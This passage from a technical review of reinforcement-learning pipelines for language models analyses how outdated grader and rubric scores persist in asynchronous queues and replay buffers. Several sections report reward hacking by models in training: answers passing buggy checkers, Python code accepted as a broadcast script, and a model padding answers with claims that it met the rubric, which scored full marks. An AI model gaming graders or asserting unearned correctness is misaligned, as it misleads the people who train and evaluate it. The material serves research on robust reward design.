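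The most serious error was in the importance ratio. The software compared the current policy with a copy of itself from the start of the update, instead of with the older policy that generated the responses. Each batch was used for only one step, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect. In runs that refreshed the generating policy every 96 updates, this "clipped" baseline ended at 11%, 28% and 10% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. With ratios computed against the generating policy and capped at 2, accuracy was 76% to 79%.

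A second error was in the data queue, which was meant to deliver batches up to 32 updates old but delivered the first batch 33 times in a row. The baseline's reward fell to zero, which looked like a failure to handle old data. With a new batch at every update and the same lag, the reward reached 0.70.

The other two problems were a random seed that never reached one of the methods and loss functions that didn't match their written descriptions. After Pan corrected the comparison, the baseline roughly matched SAN in one training framework and trailed it by 7 to 10 points in the other.

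Pan used one small model and an easy benchmark, so the sizes of these effects may differ for other models and benchmarks. But the errors are easy to make, and a standard log can look normal while they happen. Tian and colleagues and Li and colleagues both avoid the first error by recording each token's probability when the model generates it.

### A critic can keep old information

Unlike GRPO, PPO has a value network that can go out of date. This network, called the critic, predicts the expected score from each point in a response. Zhao and colleagues, who developed BRACE, show that a critic trained on old rollouts learns to predict the old policy's expected score.

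For example, from some point in a response, the old policy might solve the problem 40% of the time and the current policy 60%. The critic learns to predict 0.4, so the current policy's responses appear 0.2 better on average than they should. Correcting the policy gradient with importance ratios doesn't change the critic's prediction.

The usual correction for a critic multiplies the ratios along the response. This works poorly when the only reward comes at the end, because a short correction window doesn't reach the reward and over a long one the product can shrink almost to zero. If each token contributes a factor of 0.99, the product is 0.37 after 100 tokens but 0.00004 after 1,000. BRACE applies the ratios to at most 100 tokens and then uses the final reward without shrinking it further.

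BRACE had the best result on 13 of 16 measures across four tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, it scored 0.269, compared with 0.245 for the strongest alternative. It remained stable up to a staleness limit of 50 updates, but old data still reduced performance. In one test, the score fell from 0.39 at a limit of 5 to about 0.3 at limits of 15 and above.

A changed grader would affect the critic similarly. Suppose a lenient checker passed 80% of responses to some prompt and its replacement passes 50%. The critic still predicts 0.8 at first. A response that passes gets an advantage of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and one that fails gets −0.8 instead of −0.5, even though the new checker scored both correctly. If each update removes 5% of the critic's error, halving the error takes 14 updates.

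How much this matters depends on how the trainer uses the critic. If the critic provides only a baseline, its error mostly adds noise, because the trainer subtracts the same amount whichever token comes next. If the trainer also uses the critic to estimate later rewards, the error can make the wrong token look better. BRACE can't remove either effect, because it corrects for the change of policy and leaves the stored reward unchanged.

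### What these corrections do to an outdated score

In the earlier example, a response passed a faulty checker by exploiting a bug. Its stored advantage was +1, but under the patched checker it would be −0.58. Multiplying +1 by an importance ratio of 0.9 or 1.1 gives a slightly smaller or larger push in the wrong direction. The method from He and colleagues also multiplies by a positive number, so it can't change the sign either.

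Clipping limits how far the mistake can go. If one of the response's tokens had a probability of 0.1, a clipping limit of 1.2 stops rewarding increases once its probability reaches 0.12. The wider range in μ-GRPO allows the increase to continue to 0.5. This range helps the trainer use old responses, but it can also let the trainer learn more from old scores. μ-GRPO's other safeguard wouldn't remove this response, because it drops only responses with negative advantages.

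PACE might even be less likely to reject the response, because it discounts the time the response took to write if the policy has hardly changed. GAC may shrink an update that contains old scores, but only if the update points in nearly the same direction as the previous one.

Of these measures, only a limit on policy lag reliably removes old scores, which it does by discarding the whole rollout.

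### A grader patch at step 1,000

Suppose engineers install a patched checker just as the trainer publishes version 1,000 of the policy. The lag limit is 3, and the system scores each response when it is finished. In the table, update 1,000 starts from policy version 1,000. The last column assumes that all allowed versions contribute equally to a batch.

| Update | Oldest policy version allowed | Versions that may have old scores | Largest share of old scores |
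|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 996 | 996 to 999 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 997 to 999 | 75% |
| 1,001 | 998 | 998 and 999 | 50% |
| 1,002 | 999 | 999 | 25% |
| 1,003 | 1,000 | none | 0% |

No old scores remain after update 1,002. The actual shares of old scores may be lower, because some responses from versions 997 to 999 were unfinished when the patch arrived and so got new scores. If the patch arrives slightly later, after version 1,000 has finished some responses, the whole schedule shifts one update later.

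The old scores add up to at most one and a half batches. In the three-action example, the learner favoured the compromise action when between 40% and 60% of the labels were new, which happens here in only one update. One update is too little training to teach the policy a compromise, so the main effect is a very short delay. What the policy learned from the faulty checker in the first thousand updates is probably a much bigger problem.

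A system that scores responses after they leave the queue would have no old scores from update 1,000 onward. It could still train on responses from version 997, but the new checker would score them.

The delay grows with the lag limit. If the checker is patched at update 1,000, old scores could remain until about update 1,016 with a limit of 16 updates, 1,050 with a limit of 50, and 1,128 with a limit of 128. With μ-GRPO, the delay depends on when the patch arrives. The first round ends at update 1,024, so a patch at update 1,000 would take effect 24 updates later. If the patch came at update 1,030, just after the second round had begun, the trainer would keep using advantages from the old checker until update 2,048, which is about a quarter of the run.

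Even a short queue keeps mixing old and new rewards if the grader changes continually. When a learned reward model changes at every update and the lag limit is 3, each batch can contain scores from four versions. If each version contributes equally, the average score is 1.5 versions old.

The patch can also arrive when only some of a group's responses have finished. Scoring all the responses together, after the last one finishes, avoids the distorted advantages described in the worked example.

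### Do these systems record the reward version?

All of these systems track the policy in some way, but none of the papers describes recording which grader version produced a score, or rescoring a rollout that has already been scored and is waiting to be used. In the system by He and colleagues, workers store the policy version with each group. *DORA* attaches a policy version to each prompt, and PACE records one for every token. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the reward computation and the advantage estimates unchanged.

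μ-GRPO's stored data would be the hardest to correct. Each record contains the prompt, the response, its advantage and the token probabilities, but no separate score or grader version. One round covers 32,768 groups. After a patch, the system would have to grade every remaining group again and recompute its advantages.

The omission is understandable, because the experiments test changes in the policy while the scoring method stays fixed. The late scoring step in *DORA* would also prevent most of the problem, although the paper presents it only as a normal stage of training.

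Adding a reward version to each group would be simple and would let the trainer rescore only the outdated groups, as a replay buffer can. If the grader is slow, it may be easier to discard the waiting groups. Three batches are about 80 seconds of work at the 26 seconds per update that Li and colleagues measured for unfiltered asynchronous training.

Engineers should also log the reward version. Pan recommends logging the quantity that defines a comparison, such as each batch's identity as well as its age. If the grader changes during a run, the equivalent is the share of each batch that each grader version scored. Engineers could then see exactly when a patch took effect instead of inferring it from the policy lag.

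## Replay buffers for language models: how long old scores can last

Most asynchronous systems drop a rollout soon after using it, so they stop training on old scores shortly after a grader is patched. Some developers now keep rollouts and train on them repeatedly, as classical reinforcement learning agents do, because generating responses can take around 80% of training time. A faulty grader's score then stays in use until the buffer discards the rollout.

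### What reuse saves

Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, weigh the compute needed to generate rollouts against the harm from training on stale rollouts or reusing the same ones too often. Workers keep adding rollouts to a first-in-first-out buffer, and trainers sample from it uniformly without removing anything. On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, training with a well-chosen buffer reached the same accuracy with up to about 40% less compute. The model learned slightly less per update, but each update took less compute.

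*RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the work, models the compute needed per update. If generating the rollouts for one update takes $\mu$ times as much compute as the update itself, each update without reuse takes $1+\mu$ units in total, and the hardware is balanced when there are $\mu$ generating workers per trainer. The experiments compared six workers and two trainers with five workers and three trainers. If the first split is balanced, $\mu$ is 3 and an update takes 4 units. With the second split, an update takes $1 + 5/3 \approx 2.7$ units, a third less, and the trainers use each rollout 1.8 times on average.

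If the buffer holds $N$ rollouts and gains $R$ new ones per update, each rollout stays for $N/R$ updates. The best average number of uses is then

$$y^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho + R/N}} ,$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the stored rollouts are correlated. With $\mu = 3$, $\rho = 0.1$ and a stay of 50 updates, the answer is 5 uses. If generation became four times as expensive, it would be 10.

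The same ratio, $N/R$, limits how long an old score can last. If each update adds 64 new rollouts to a buffer that holds 6,400, the last old score leaves the buffer 100 updates after a patch. The learner in the three-action example would then favour the compromise from the 40th update to the 60th.

The theory behind the formula doesn't cover a grader patch, because it assumes the bias from an old rollout is at most proportional to how far the policy's weights have moved since a worker generated it.

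Reusing rollouts can also hurt training when the grader stays the same. In *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B learned more slowly and ended at a lower level when a fixed share of the previous step's rollouts was reused. *ReFlow* therefore limits the age of the data, caps the replayed share of each batch and gives replayed rollouts less weight. It raised training throughput to as much as 2.06 times that of other systems, with comparable or better model performance. If half of a batch is replayed at half weight, replay supplies a third of the update. The cap and lower weight would also limit the influence of replayed rollouts with old scores, but not of rollouts whose scores became old before their first use.

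ReFlow also proves that a small amount of biased replay can make a single update more accurate, because it reduces noise by more than it adds bias. This is less reassuring after a grader patch, because a grader's mistake can bias every update in the same direction, while noise averages out over many updates.

### Four ways to discard rollouts

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that prioritised replay usually harms language models unless priority also falls with age. Their method, FreshPER, stores each complete episode with its reward $r_i$ and the step at which the system collected it. An episode that is $\Delta_i$ steps old has the priority

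$$p_i = (|r_i| + \varepsilon)\,e^{-\Delta_i/\tau} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $\tau$ is usually 500 steps. The trainer draws episodes in proportion to $p_i^{0.6}$. Once the buffer holds 50,000 episodes, it discards the one with the lowest priority to make room for a new one.

On a task that requires searching for answers, FreshPER's peak success rate was 0.742, compared with 0.508 without replay and 0.336 with priority but no age decay. On a simple box-pushing puzzle, the corresponding peak scores were 2.30, 0.49 and −0.91. The puzzle results depended heavily on the rate of decay, and with $\tau = 1{,}500$ the method did as badly as with no decay.

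A hard age limit is simpler. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, remove each rollout from the buffer after 10 training steps. They keep all the fresh rollouts in each batch and add half as many from the buffer, so replayed rollouts make up a third of the batch. They favor stored rollouts with large advantages, positive or negative.

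Compared with GRPO, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.61 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.60 points for one with 1.7 billion and 1.66 points for one with 4 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model's gain is uncertain because the method's results varied by more than two points across three training runs. An 8-billion-parameter model, tested in a single run, showed no gain. Raising the age limit from 10 to 60 steps lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

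*HarnessX* (2026) presents a system that improves a model together with its *harness*, the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around it. Each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system uses the results to update both. A FIFO buffer keeps the scored attempts. If it holds $C$ attempts and each round adds $s$, the stated maximum lag is $\lfloor C/s \rfloor$ rounds. The experiments used a four-round window and five training steps per round.

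Training the model in addition to the harness raised peak success from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA, a set of research questions, and from 49% to 54% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Both results come from the tasks used for training, so they don't show how well the gains carry over to new tasks.

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) replay successes from an earlier run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400 steps, generated 64 answers per question with the trained model, and kept those that passed verification. They then restarted training from the beginning, with 16 fresh answers and 2 stored ones in each group. The second run matched the first run's best accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition after 135 steps instead of 380, and its own best was 39.9%, up from 38.2%. Accuracy rose from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025 and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023.

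These experiments show that old rollouts can be useful, but they all use fixed rewards, so the effect of a changed reward has to be inferred from each buffer's design. The table assumes that the developers patch the grader but don't rescore or clear the buffer.

| Design | What the buffer stores | How a rollout leaves | How long an old score could stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | complete rollouts | the oldest goes when the buffer is full | $N/R$ updates |
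| FreshPER | episodes with reward and collection step | the lowest priority goes when the buffer is full | no fixed limit |
| Yoo and colleagues | single rollouts with their advantages | after 10 steps | about 10 updates |
| *HarnessX* | attempts with reward and harness version | the oldest goes when the buffer is full | 3 more rounds, or 15 updates |
| Zhang and colleagues | answers that passed verification | no rule for removal | the whole second run |

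Another advantage of the design from Yoo and colleagues is that every batch keeps its fresh rollouts, so at least two thirds of the scores are new from the first update after the patch. In the three-action example, the learner chose the right action once 60% of the labels were new, so with this design it would skip the compromise. This assumes that an old rollout has no more influence than a new one, which priority can change.

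### How priority favours false passes

Suppose a faulty checker scores a wrong answer 1 instead of 0. FreshPER gives this false pass the highest base priority, while a correctly scored failure gets only $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the false pass ranks above a brand-new failure until it is about 2,300 steps old.

The rule for discarding episodes makes this worse. With 128 prompts and eight attempts at each, the system collects 1,024 episodes per iteration. A first-in, first-out buffer of 50,000 episodes would replace all of them in 49 iterations. FreshPER discards failures first, so after a while its buffer contains almost only passes, and each new pass replaces the oldest one. If half of all attempts pass, a pass stays in the buffer for about 98 iterations.

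Now the developers patch the checker, and the pass rate falls to 20%. Only about 205 new passes enter the buffer per iteration, so the last false pass leaves after roughly 244 iterations. A stricter checker therefore makes the old checker's mistakes stay in the buffer longer. Age decay offers little protection over this period. If each iteration adds one step of age, the trainer still draws a 244-step-old pass three quarters as often as a new one.

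Using advantage as the priority causes a similar problem, although the mistakes don't last as long under a 10-step limit. If the model can't yet solve a prompt, seven of eight responses might fail while the eighth passes by exploiting a bug. The eighth response's advantage would be $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, the largest possible in a group of eight. Yoo and colleagues' method draws each rollout with probability proportional to the square root of its advantage's magnitude, so it would draw the false pass 1.6 times as often as a rollout from an evenly split group. Each draw would also push the policy 2.65 times as hard, making the combined influence 4.3 times as large. Under a correct grader, all eight responses would fail and the group would have no influence.

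Yoo and colleagues chose this priority because rare successes on hard prompts are valuable. With the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, they found that passes were the minority in 99% of the highest-priority groups. A false pass on a hard prompt looks exactly like a rare success.

False passes may also recur. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies test suites that accept wrong code on particular programming tasks. These errors persist and go in only one direction, so more samples don't cancel them out. However, in a GRPO experiment on 250 such tasks, the amount of wrong code that earned reward stayed flat during training. The experiment didn't test whether prioritised replay would change this.

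*ExGRPO* (2025) reports a closer parallel, which it calls a snowball effect. Some stored responses reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and repeatedly training on them can entrench the flaws. The grader checks only the final answer, so the bad reasoning stays in the buffer. Although that grader doesn't change during training, a false pass should entrench errors in the same way.

### Groups that span two verifiers

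HarnessX compares all stored attempts at the same task, whichever version of the harness produced them, so its verifier has to stay fixed. If developers patched the verifier during a run, every group of attempts would contain scores from both the old and new verifiers for the next three rounds.

The direction of the resulting error depends on the task. Suppose that in each round, one attempt at a GAIA task exploits a bug and the other doesn't. A full group holds eight attempts from four rounds. The table sums the advantages of the four exploiting attempts, so a positive number means that training favours the exploit.

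| Rounds since the patch | Honest attempts pass | Honest attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0 | +4.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | +3.1 |
| 2 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| 3 | −3.1 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −4.0 | 0 |

If the honest attempts pass, training starts to discourage the exploit immediately, though the old scores weaken the correction. If they fail, the old false passes are the only successes in the group, so training keeps reinforcing the exploit for three rounds, a fifth of a 15-round run.

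False passes can also enter the buffer without a patch. In one HarnessX run with a frozen model, a new tool raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%, but some of the new passes occurred only because the output matched formats the verifier accepted. The system detected this and restricted the tool two rounds later. If the run had also trained the model, the false passes from those rounds would have stayed in the buffer with full reward after the system restricted the tool.

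### What rescoring a store of successes can't restore

RLEP's store has no age limit, so a false pass could affect training until the end of the second run. For example, the patched checker might reject all 16 fresh answers to a question while 2 stored answers that exploit the old bug keep their passing scores. Each stored answer would then have an advantage of +2.83, and each fresh one would have −0.35. Training would make any fresh answers that use the same exploit less likely. But even if 15 of the fresh answers used it, their advantages would total −5.3, compared with +5.7 for the two stored answers. Ignoring importance ratios and clipping, the net effect would still favour the exploit.

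Rescoring the two stored answers would fix this, since all 18 answers would then fail and the group would have no effect. Rescoring can't recover correct answers that the old checker rejected, because RLEP doesn't keep rejected answers.

For example, suppose 24 of the 64 answers to a question are correct, 15 written as fractions and 9 as decimals. The old checker accepts the fractions, rejects the decimals, and wrongly accepts 5 incorrect answers, so the store contains 20. Rescoring removes the 5 incorrect answers but can't recover the 9 decimals, because they were never stored. RLEP also requires at least two accepted answers per question, so some questions may be missing from the store entirely.

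Other buffers lose data in less obvious ways. FreshPER discards low-reward episodes first, so answers that a faulty checker wrongly failed are among the first it removes. Yoo and colleagues drop every group in which all the scores are equal. If the old checker failed a whole group, that group is no longer in the buffer to be rescored, even if the new checker would pass half of it.

*Learning to Adjudicate* (2026) keeps at most eight successful attempts per input, ranked by total reward. It scores new and replayed attempts with the same reward pipeline. If it rescores attempts each time they are reused, fixing the grader would also correct the scores of stored attempts, but it wouldn't recover good attempts that were discarded because the old grader ranked them below the top eight.

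Updating an advantage is also different from rescoring a response. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a system that trains on the same batch up to four times. Before each reuse, it recalibrates the advantages according to how likely the current policy is to produce each response, but it keeps the stored pass-or-fail results. A false pass therefore still counts as a pass in every calculation, for up to four updates.

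To be able to repair a store of successful answers, a developer has to keep the failed ones too. Zhang and colleagues found that replaying failures alongside successes brought no measurable improvement, so there was little reason to keep the failures for training. But if the checker were patched, the new version could grade all 64 answers and select the successes again, which would take far less compute than regenerating the answers.

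Another remedy is an age limit. *DyJR* (2026) also stores only successful responses, but it removes each one after a fixed number of steps. Once that many steps have passed since a patch, the buffer contains only responses that passed the new grader. The decimal answers can then return if the model still writes them.

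## Rubrics and graders that change during language-model training

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it cannot judge the quality of a research report or medical advice. To score those, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge each response against it. Editing one sentence of the rubric can change the reward, and several recent systems make such edits automatically throughout training, so the reward changes routinely.

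### How a rubric becomes a reward

One of the science questions that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, used for training asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Its rubric includes 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with its temperature. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the share of the available points:

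$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k} .$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $J_k(y)$ is the judge's verdict on response $y$, usually 0 or 1. A response that meets only the first and last of these three criteria scores 14/23, or about 0.61. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a response loses points for each fault it has.

The reward version includes the criteria, their weights, the judge model and the judge's instructions, because a change to any of them can make a stored score wrong.

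### How DR Tulu adds and drops criteria

In *DR Tulu*, first released in November 2025, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. The rubrics for its answers change throughout training.

1. Before training, the system searches for documents about each question, and a language model writes initial criteria from them. These *persistent* criteria stay in force for the whole run.
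2. At each step, the model in training writes eight answers to each of 32 questions.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the eight answers to a question, the searches behind them and the existing rubric. It may add up to five criteria, which describe either strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover or faults such as copying sources word for word.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers on the persistent criteria, the added criteria that are still active and the new ones.
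5. The system drops every added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It keeps at most five of the others, choosing those whose scores vary most.

The table shows step 5 for four answers, with room for only two added criteria. The judge in DR Tulu can also give half marks.

| Added criterion | Scores | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two retrieval methods | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | kept |
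| Fault: contains irrelevant code | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.43 | kept |
| Discusses recent work | 1, ½, ½, ½ | 0.22 | dropped |
| Has a clear introduction | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | dropped |

Dropping the last criterion does no immediate harm, because GRPO can't learn from a score that every answer shares. But the rule also removes a criterion once it has worked. If the model stops writing irrelevant code, every answer gets the same score on that criterion, and the rule drops it. The model could then start writing irrelevant code again without penalty until GPT-4.1 identifies the fault again.

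The code example comes from a small test in which Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python programs. The system added criteria against them, and the programs became rarer than in a run with one fixed criterion. In the main experiments, turning off the added criteria lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap grew during training. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the gain came from the other parts of the method.

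### Old criteria are not old scores

DR Tulu keeps a buffer of active criteria, some of which may be hundreds of steps old. The judge applies these criteria afresh to each new answer, whereas a replay buffer stores old rollouts with the scores they already received. An old criterion is part of the current reward for as long as the system keeps it, so its age alone doesn't make any score stale.

In the delivery robot example, the manager's original rule of minus 1 point per minute still applies after the lobby penalty is added, so the robot should remember it. But the rewards in the old records of lobby trips are out of date because they leave out the penalty.

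Adding a criterion to a rubric can make old scores wrong even when the answers haven't changed. Suppose an answer about pH met all three criteria and scored 23/23. The system then adds a criterion worth 7 points, which the answer doesn't meet. An identical new answer scores 23/30, or 0.77. If a trainer put the stored answer in a group with seven identical new ones, the stored answer would get an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, only because it was scored before the criterion was added.

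If a badly worded criterion stays in the rubric, every new judgment that uses it repeats the mistake, so relabelling can't help until someone edits the criterion.

When a rubric changes, a system that has stored a separate verdict for each criterion can avoid much of the rescoring. The judge in DR Tulu evaluates one criterion at a time. With such a judge, rescoring 50,000 stored answers on ten criteria each would take 500,000 judgments, but adding one criterion to each rubric would take only 50,000. The system could then recompute the totals by arithmetic, which it couldn't do if it had stored only total scores.

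### Which rubric scores a delayed answer

DR Tulu trains on answers generated one step earlier, like the asynchronous method of Noukhovitch and colleagues. The system scores the answers and revises the rubrics before sending a batch to the trainer. Each answer therefore keeps its score from the rubric in use when the model wrote it, including any criteria GPT-4.1 wrote after reading that answer.

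This score is almost never out of date when the trainer uses it, because each question has its own rubric, which changes only when that question comes up. The run went through its questions 14.5 times in 4,000 steps, so a given question returned about every 276 steps, while the trainer uses an answer just one step after it is generated.

A long-lived replay buffer would turn this advantage into a problem. Suppose GPT-4.1 adds a criterion for a question after finding a fault, and the trainer keeps replaying earlier answers to that question. For about 276 steps, until new answers arrive, all training on the question would use old scores, even if most other scores in the buffer were current.

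Some changes affect every question at once. DR Tulu had a separate reward for citations that exist and support their claims. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and its many judge calls greatly slowed training. Citation quality later fell, so they turned the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000.

With a one-step delay, each switch could leave at most about one batch of 256 answers, in a run of about a million, with scores from the previous setting. The later decline in citation quality is more important, and stale scores can't explain it, since training continued for 2,700 steps after the first switch. A well-learned behaviour can fade once its reward is gone, which is also a reason to be cautious about dropping criteria that no longer separate the answers.

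### Training the model that writes the rubrics

In DR Tulu, the criteria change but the models that write and apply them don't. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also trains the rubric writer. One 8-billion-parameter model both answers questions and writes rubrics, while a smaller judge stays fixed. Training alternates between the two tasks every 50 steps. The model gets a higher reward for rubric writing when its criteria lead the judge to score a preferred answer well above a rejected one.

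Many of these pairs consist of a current answer and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that the model has improved since. The system keeps the older answers in a buffer with their questions and step numbers but no scores, and scores them from scratch with each new rubric.

It is less clear how EvoLM scores the rollouts that train the answering role. EvoLM keeps four batches in progress, and the policy that generates them can be up to four steps behind the trainer. Neither the main text nor the implementation appendix specifies whether a delayed answer is scored by the rubric writer from when the answer was generated or by a later version. The two roles share weights by default, which makes this harder to infer.

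The system writes one rubric per question and uses it for all eight answers, so the answers in a group should all be scored with the same rubric. If the workers prepare batches in order, only the first four of every 50 answer-training steps could use rubrics from before the writer's latest updates. Li and colleagues also varied how often the roles alternate. Average performance was 67.9% when they switched every 2 steps, 69.3% at 50 and 68.7% at 100. Switching every 2 steps should make any mismatch between rubrics most frequent, and it gave the lowest score, but the difference is small and could have other causes.

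*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question by doing everything within one step. The policy writes several answers, the rubric generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer on every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. The system then uses these scores to update the policy and the rubric generator. All the rubrics come from the same version of the generator, so the average includes no superseded reward. The same is true when PEBBLE averages its three reward networks.

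*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same timing for agents that answer questions through a series of searches. The current rubric model writes criteria for each action and scores it, then both the agent and the rubric model learn from that batch, so the scorer's weights change too. The rubric model is trained to make its scores for an attempt's actions add up to the final result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This should keep scores from successive versions on a similar scale. Reward models trained only on comparisons lack this safeguard.

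ARCO also changes its reward on a schedule. The policy learns only from the final result for the first few epochs, and from the rubric scores after that. Each batch is used to train the models right after it is scored, so no labels from the old reward remain after the switch.

| System | Delay before training | Rubric that scores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 1 step | the question's rubric when the model wrote the answer, with criteria added from that group |
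| EvoLM | up to 4 steps | not specified |
| EvoRubrics | none | rubrics from the current generator |
| ARCO | none | criteria from the current rubric model |

ARCO answered 42.8% of one set of search questions correctly, compared with 38.0% when it used three fixed criteria. This result supports writing criteria for each action, but none of these papers tests fresh rubric scores against delayed ones.

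### Editing a rubric because the policy has found a flaw

A criterion can stop working because the model has learned to satisfy its wording without doing the task. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a sports broadcast script where the rubric checked only whether the output was a script. The model returned Python code, and the judge accepted it as a script. In another case, the rubric for an Arabic prompt covered the content but not the language, and the model mixed in Chinese characters.

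CARE checks for such flaws at every training step. It compares the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the top answer seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the exploit. An answer that breaks one of these added rules gets a total score of zero. If the judge finds no exploit, it identifies the main difference in quality between the two answers and turns that difference into a stricter criterion.

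Stale scores do the most harm after this kind of edit. Suppose a group has seven broadcast scripts that score 0.8 and one Python program that scores 1. The program's advantage is +2.65, and each script's is −0.38. After the edit, the program scores 0, so its advantage becomes −2.65 and each script's becomes +0.38. If the trainer still used the old scores, it would strongly reward the behaviour that the edit was meant to stop.

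It isn't clear whether CARE rescores the answers after each rubric edit. Its pseudocode scores the answers, edits the rubric and then updates the policy "using updated" criteria, which would require scoring the answers again. But in discussing their results, Li and colleagues write that a revised rubric takes effect when its prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later. If so, the answer that revealed the flaw still earns its full reward in the current update. The main run lasted 300 steps, so each prompt came up only about three times, including once before its rubric could have been edited. The training reward also dipped around steps 100 and 200, which fits a delayed effect.

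Editing the rubric during training worked well in tests by Li and colleagues, who compared each model's answers with GPT-4.1 references on 300 prompts. With a fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With CARE, which edits the rubric, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300, averaged over three runs. Adding stricter quality criteria without repairing exploits gave fast early gains that began to reverse around step 200.

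The repairs depend on the judge being right, because a mistaken rule can reduce a good answer's score to zero. Two stronger models reviewed the decisions to repair a rubric, and both agreed with 95.2% of them. Without the reference answer, both agreed with only 65.3%. This suggests that rewriting a rubric from the policy's answers alone could fairly often replace good labels with bad ones.

### Fresh scores still add up

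Li and colleagues also prove a result about what remains after a rubric changes. They consider an idealised form of training in which each update maximises the current reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. After $T$ updates, the policy is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\, r_t(x,y)\Big),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at update $t$ and $\eta_t$ sets the size of that update. The final policy therefore depends on the sum of every reward version, although each update used only current scores.

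For the script prompt, 100 updates under the flawed rubric would give the Python program a lead of $100 \times 0.2 = 20$ over a broadcast script, in units of $\eta$. Each update under the edited rubric would reduce that lead by 0.8, eliminating it after 25 updates. The correction would take a quarter as many updates as the original mistake because the edit changed the score sharply.

In the three-action example, this idealised learner behaves like one that never discards a record. After $N$ updates with the old reward and $m$ with the new one, the sums are $N$ for A, $m$ for B and $0.6(N+m)$ for C. The compromise, C, has the largest sum from $m = 0.67N$ to $m = 1.5N$, even though the learner has no replay buffer.

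In real training, however, the policy samples only a few answers at each update and may never produce the one that scores highest under the new reward. Many systems, including DR Tulu, also penalise distance from the starting model, which makes the influence of older rewards fade, much as discounting does. Still, the result shows that removing stale labels doesn't return the policy to where it would have been under the new rubric alone.

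### How far scores move when a judge becomes stricter

Wang and colleagues measured the size of such a correction. They compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from complete answers written by a teacher model that has seen the rubric. In distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They then trained both versions against the same judge.

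The model that began with fine-tuning learned to praise its own answers. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it described the steps of a derivation without carrying them out, then added that the response was factual, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks, while an answer from the distilled model that contained actual formulas scored 0.648.

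After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned model's responses and 1.7% of the distilled model's. Wang and colleagues had the same judge rescore the flagged responses and told it not to give credit for claims of correctness alone. The table gives the average score over all responses, flagged or not.

| Preparation | Original score | After regrading |
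|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Assuming the unflagged responses kept their scores, the fine-tuned model's flagged responses lost an average of about 0.57 points each, where full marks is 1. The judge model, rubrics and responses did not change, so the instruction accounts for nearly all of this drop.

The stricter scores may still contain errors, because the phrase search could have missed some empty claims and the judge might have been too harsh on some flagged answers that did contain the required content. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on a mixture of old and corrected scores, so the experiment measures how wrong the labels were but not how much harm they would do in a replay buffer.

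The size of the correction also depended on what the model had learned to do. Lowering every response's score by the same amount would not affect GRPO, but the new instruction hardly changed the distilled model's average score and more than halved the fine-tuned model's. In a group with both honest answers and empty claims, such a correction could change which answers training favours.

The empty claims became more common as training went on, so the newest responses before a correction to the judge would probably have the least reliable scores. Recency weighting would favour those responses over older ones with fewer empty claims. A developer who has just fixed a judge therefore shouldn't assume that the latest stored scores are the safest to keep.

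## What rollouts preserve without their reward labels

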